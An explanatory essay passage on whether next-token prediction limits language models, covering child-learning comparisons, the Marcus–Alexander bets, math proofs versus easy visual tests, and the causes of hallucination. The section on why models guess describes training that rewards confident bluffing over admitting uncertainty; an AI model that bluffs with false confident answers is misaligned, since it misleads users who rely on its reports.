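A stronger objection is that children blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. They get plenty of other information through touch and hearing, but a lack of visual data alone can't explain why a text-only model fails at something a blind child can do.

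### Models that learn from a child's share

A more direct way to study the gap is to train models on as little language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, which first ran in 2023, limits participants to 100 million words, slightly more than its organizers think a child hears by the age of 12. The texts include transcripts of conversations with children, film subtitles and children's books. On the competition's tests, which concentrated on grammar and language understanding, the winning entry did better than models trained on trillions of words. The winner had a modified design and learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of them. Many entrants trained their models on easy text before hard text, as parents might, but this mostly made little difference.

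So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn grammar. But the winner had gone through its text hundreds of times, which no child does, and the organizers later limited entrants to ten passes. Grammar was also much easier to learn from so little text than facts about the world. The best model of 2024 scored about 86% on a test of grammar but under 60% on one of basic world knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. Another track that year allowed pictures as well as text, but no entry beat the organizers' own models.

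In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues went further by training a network on the experience of one child. A boy in Australia had worn a camera on his head for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of his waking hours, the researchers took 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to match frames with utterances rather than to predict words. It gave similar representations to a frame and what someone was saying at that moment, and different ones to frames and utterances that did not belong together.

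The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four frames from the recordings. It picked the matching frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. The new network's score fell to 35% with pictures of objects on a plain background, which look quite unlike the boy's home. In 2025, Vong and Brenden Lake repeated the work with over 500 hours of recordings from three children, and networks trained on each child's recordings could learn to match words with objects.

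This is good evidence that some early word learning needs neither inborn knowledge of particular objects nor enormous amounts of data. But it covers only a small part of what a two-year-old knows, mostly names for visible things. The network also received written words, so it didn't have to pick them out of continuous speech. And the boy directed the camera when he turned towards a noise or picked up a toy to look at it, so the network benefited from his choices of data without having to make its own.

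Researchers have not yet given models trained on children's experience the tests that older children take. Tan and colleagues wanted to compare such models with children but had no access to one that could answer questions.

### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, one of the researchers behind the teapot study, thinks the most important difference is the purpose of the learning. With Yiu and Kosoy, she compares language models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children learn this way too, but they also discover things nobody has told them, by acting on the world and seeing what happens. The three researchers argue that nothing in a language model's training serves this second purpose.

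Their main example is a machine called a blicket detector, which lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Some versions need only one of the right blocks, and others need two together. Since the researchers invented both the machine and the word "blicket", children can't have heard how it works. Four-year-olds who were free to play with it worked out which blocks mattered and made it go. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to ChatGPT and two Google models, including which blocks a child had put on the machine and whether it lit up. The models did not work out the rule. Some cited the researchers' earlier papers as the source of their answers.

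However, these models only read about experiments that somebody else had chosen. The researchers also tested two reinforcement-learning programs, which could act on the machine, and those also did badly despite far more practice than the children had. So learning from text can't explain all the failures, and being able to act is not enough to succeed.

In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own trials on a text version of the blicket detector. The models reliably worked out the rule when one block was enough to activate the detector, but had trouble when it took two. Adults show the same bias, while young children are more open to the less usual two-block rule. The models' conclusions therefore resembled adults' more than children's, as one would expect if the models had absorbed adults' assumptions from text. This partly supports Gopnik. But the models could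 experiment and learn from the results, and they did better when the researchers had them list possible rules and eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

Language models have also made new discoveries where a computer can check the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, then runs and scores each new version and builds on the best ones. It found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The models' knowledge of programming came from people, but this method was not in any text they could have been trained on.

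Gopnik's contrast therefore describes two ways of learning better than two kinds of learner. Base training only passes on what is in the text, but the same model can later act and get results back. Yiu and colleagues themselves say that reinforcement-learning systems come closer to seeking the truth. Children also copy a lot. They often repeat every step an adult shows them, including steps that obviously do nothing, and they tend to believe what they hear until something contradicts it.

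Even models that experiment differ from children in some ways. People chose the problem for AlphaEvolve and wrote the program that scored its attempts, whereas nobody has to tell a four-year-old to find out what makes a machine light up. Most of what models can try out is software or mathematics, where a check takes seconds, rather than physical objects. Their parameters also usually stop changing once developers release them, so in one important sense they stop learning. A child who works out the blicket detector on Monday will probably still know how it works on Friday, but a chatbot with fixed parameters can use Monday's results only if the text it reads includes them, either because someone added them or because they were saved in its notes.

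## What wrong answers can show about the limits of prediction

When a chatbot confidently gets an easy question wrong, many people conclude that it can't reason at all. They argue that anything able to reason would have got the question right. Since the model learned by predicting text, they also conclude that prediction can't lead to reasoning.

Children are a counterexample to the first step. Many five-year-olds say that a row has more counters after someone spreads it out, yet nobody doubts that they can reason. The last step doesn't follow either, because even if one model can't reason, the cause could be its size, its training text or the way it processes images, rather than next-token prediction.

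A better argument from critics is that models fail at tasks much easier than ones they can do, and the comparison with children doesn't refute this so easily. A child's mistakes usually fit the child's general level. A child who can do fractions rarely miscounts five apples, so adults who see the fractions can assume the child can count. A model may prove a theorem and then miscount the mugs in a picture. Critics conclude that the model can't have proved the theorem with the ability a person would use, because a person with that ability could also count the mugs.

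Both arguments depend on a present failure being a sign of a permanent limit, so it matters whether the failures that critics pointed to in the past have lasted.

### Marcus's list and Alexander's bet

For his 2020 essay in The Gradient, Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences and recorded how it continued them. In GPT-2's completions, two trophies on a table plus another made five, four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. GPT-2 was right about 21% of the time on a small set of test questions that Marcus had recently introduced.

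Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one component of comprehension, since people understand plenty of sentences they didn't predict, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. This shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, but it doesn't address Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would require understanding. Marcus concluded that learning from data alone had so far failed, despite every advantage, and that it was time to consider other approaches.

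In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports the results of putting the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they are marked. It also got four and a half out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one of those six, the original GPT-3's continuation had a person die after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples.

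Some of the remaining errors came from the prompts. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but people from New Jersey rarely say that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable prediction. When Alexander asked what such a person's first language most likely was, the model answered English.

In a second post at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that he had also given Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, a gap of about one and a half questions out of 15. Marcus took GPT's mistakes to show that it had no model of the world. One child proves little, but her mistakes raise a problem for that argument. If she had a model of the world and didn't always use it, the same could be true of GPT-3.

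Marcus answered that larger models had only seen more of how people string words together. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and his colleague Ernest Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to find the failures. The bet would have settled little, since almost anyone would make mistakes if given trick questions for a day. Alexander complained that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve. But he conceded that fixing a model's errors doesn't prove that it understands, because a programmer could also fix the blunders of ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from 1966.

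Alexander made a different bet, for $100, with a commenter called Vitor, who did name a problem. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Vitor thought this was because it lacked an internal world model, while Alexander thought a slightly better language model would mostly fix it. They agreed on five descriptions, including a library scene in stained glass in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if some program got at least three right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

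Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but an independent evaluation went against him, and newer programs fell short again in January 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found that Google's program managed four of the five pictures, all but the raven. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) reported that ChatGPT 4o had finally met the terms. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet as written, but denied that AI had mastered composition, the building of wholes from parts. Five pictures can't establish general mastery of composition, but a program did within three years what Vitor had predicted would be very hard.

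Neither result shows that size alone was enough, because OpenAI had also post-trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions, and ChatGPT 4o draws pictures by a different method from DALL-E 2. Marcus later described his main claim more narrowly, saying in a comment at Astral Codex Ten that more training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. This narrower claim has some support, since much of the later progress came from post-training and longer reasoning. But his 2020 inference still fails, because the models that now handle his GPT-2 examples well also started with next-token prediction, and nobody built grammar or concepts into them.

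### Hard proofs and easy pictures

The argument from uneven ability doesn't depend on any particular failure lasting. Tenenbaum notes that in late 2024 OpenAI's o1 matched the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest, but could not successfully play tic-tac-toe. A year later, GPT-5.2 had a perfect AIME score but still struggled with a contest for third and fourth graders. (Contests for children that young often use pictures, so some of the trouble may have been in seeing the question.)

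Models have since become far better at hard problems. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains the two kinds of sameness the conjecture compares. Two spaces have the same topology if some one-to-one matching of their points is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such matching is also free of corners and infinitely steep points in both directions. The function y = x³ meets the first condition but not the second, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero.

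According to the conjecture, every space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. The model constructed one that isn't. To show this, it had to rule out every possible smooth equivalence between the two, which nobody can do by trying maps one at a time. The usual method is to find a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, and show that it differs for these two.

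The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step against definitions and axioms. That proof covers one such space, while the model's papers include an argument that there are infinitely many. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the papers contain two separate proofs and only one is in Lean so far. The other proof builds on Morrison's earlier research, and Morrison has started a project to write it in Lean.

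Other old questions had been settled earlier in the year. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Quanta Magazine reported that a language model had found a structure on the six-dimensional sphere that mathematicians had been trying to find since 1947.

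Nobody had written these answers down, so the models could not have retrieved them, and Lean rejects a proof that only sounds right. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, the Lean proof is reasoning. The proof doesn't show what prediction alone can do, because the model was almost certainly also trained with reinforcement learning.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions, made up of 136 starting questions and three close variants of each. The researchers kept a question only if some earlier model had got it wrong, and kept a starting question and its variants only if at least three of four people had solved the starting question without tools.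 They gave every question six times to each of 18 models, nearly all of them newer than the questions.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each of those 16 answers would get them all right only 85% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was wrong about 2% of the time but still got all 16 right for 92% of the families, because its errors fell almost entirely on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

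Individual adults got 91% of the starting questions right, a lower score than the best models got. Nobody tested whether a person would be right 16 times in a row. If errors were independent, someone who is right 91% of the time would manage that only about one time in five.

Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors, and it attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these. With the higher reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

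The order of difficulty for models was nearly the reverse of the order for people. People did worst on mathematics and verbal reasoning (76% and 77%) and best on pictures (84%), while models averaged 98% on mathematics and 83% on pictures. The two sets of questions were not identical, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were also negatively correlated (−0.64). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

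This weakens the argument from uneven ability, because "easy" in that argument means easy for people. Alexander describes his own brain as a supercomputer that has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers, even though it can recognize faces and catch balls, which take an enormous amount of computation. Anyone who found logic easy and pictures hard could write an exam that makes people look absurd. It could include a question from Kelly and colleagues about an event that never happened, to which three out of four adults responded by naming a real treaty.

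A model's abilities clearly don't develop in the order a child's do, so its success on a hard problem is poor evidence that it will manage an easy one. This matters to anyone who relies on a model. But failing the easy problem doesn't show that the model solved the hard one without reasoning. A mathematician with bad eyesight may miscount the mugs on a table because she can't see them well, even though she reasons well.

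The pattern of errors within families also counts against a missing ability. A pupil who doesn't understand borrowing will fail most subtractions that need it. But when one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family, it usually failed only one of the four versions, and different models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one version but made few errors on the other three. Something about that version is hard for models, but the cause must be much narrower than an inability to reason about space.

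### Why models guess

When a language model gives a false answer confidently, the confidence has causes separate from those of the error. Many people find the confidence more damning, because the model could have answered "I don't know" instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

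Suppose a base model's training text never mentions someone's birthday. The model keeps its loss lowest by spreading its probability over all the possible dates. The software then picks one, and the finished sentence looks as certain as any other sentence about a birthday, because people who write such sentences usually know the date. The reader sees only the date, not the probabilities that showed the model's uncertainty. A preschooler makes a similar mistake when they claim to know which of two toys is in a box because one of them came to mind.

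Kalai and colleagues proved a minimum rate for such errors when the facts follow no pattern:

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of examples in the training data, s is the share that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. If N is 100 million, s is 20%, m is 364 (the wrong dates in a year) and δ is zero, almost certainly at least 18% of the model's answers will be false.

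Facts that appear only once help estimate how many never appear. If a fifth of all statements about birthdays are about people whose birthday is mentioned only once, then roughly a fifth of further questions about birthdays will be about people whose birthday was never mentioned.

This minimum applies to any system whose probabilities match a body of text, even an error-free one, whether or not the system produces one token at a time. It disappears once a system stops matching the text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) mentions a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But that proof concerns computable models in general, not prediction specifically, and a model that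 is allowed to decline to answer can still avoid hallucinating.

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but it often rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their ratings also encourages bluffing. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4's base version assigned to its answers matched how often they were right well, and reinforcement learning made the match worse.

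Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. To choose correctly, a model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can evaluate their own answers reasonably well.

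Kelly and colleagues found that current models also differ in how often they express doubt. On the questions they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. When a second model classified the same answers, the figures were lower but the order was the same. The researchers didn't classify correct answers this way, so we can't tell from these figures whether models hedge more when they are wrong.

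All these models started with next-token prediction, so prediction alone can't explain why some hedge several times as often as others. The cause must be something their developers did differently, most likely in post-training. Confidence in a wrong answer also isn't a reliable sign of weak reasoning. OpenAI's models hedged least, yet one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best on the exam.

### What a limit of prediction would look like

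Before attributing a failure to prediction itself, one would want to see it in models of all sizes, with different training data, and after post-training. If a larger model or different data removes the failure, the cause was the model's size or its training data. If post-training removes it, it is at most a limit of base models. One would also want an explanation of why prediction would cause the failure, because today's models share other features that could cause it, including their network design and the division of text into tokens.

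Wrong answers caused by the form of the input can look like a general limit of prediction, as they do when models count letters. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts, and models from other companies did no better. The word reaches such a model in a few pieces, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, first spells the word out and then counts correctly.

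Models have had trouble with pictures for longer, but they are improving fast. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 31% of the visual families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 74% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 90%. There is also no obvious reason why learning to predict should make it harder to count mugs in a picture than to prove theorems.

Altered riddles are a better candidate for a limit of prediction, because the training objective suggests why models get them wrong. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 texts that begin with a well-known riddle give the usual version. A model that ignores the details will be wrong about only one text in 1,000, so it gains little by learning to read more closely. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, models answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. But the objective still slightly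 favors close reading, because the altered riddle continues differently and a model that uses the changed details will predict it better. It would favor close reading more strongly if the training text included more altered riddles, or if models were also rewarded for right answers. People make the same kind of mistake when they say that the soup on the table gets warmer because Ali turned on the stove.

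In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) review many weaknesses they call fundamental. For example, when a text updates a piece of information several times, the earlier versions interfere with a model's recall of the latest one far more than with a person's. Some of the researchers they cite blame the training objective for failures of this kind, because it favors completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. Others blame the way models spread their attention over a long text, or the lack of a body that acts in the world. We can't tell from the failures alone which explanation is right. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same text with a different objective and see whether the interference went away.

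No known failure meets all the conditions, though someone may yet find one. Two come close. Base models repeat popular mistakes, and they make up answers when their training text lacks the facts. Both failures follow from the training objective. Larger models still have them, because matching the text more closely means matching its mistakes, and the text will always leave out some facts. Post-training can greatly reduce both failures, so they are limits of prediction on its own, not of every system built on it.

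They are also limits on what a base model outputs rather than on its ability to work out the answer. For example, a model may be able to add but still give the wrong total when it completes a careless pupil's homework.
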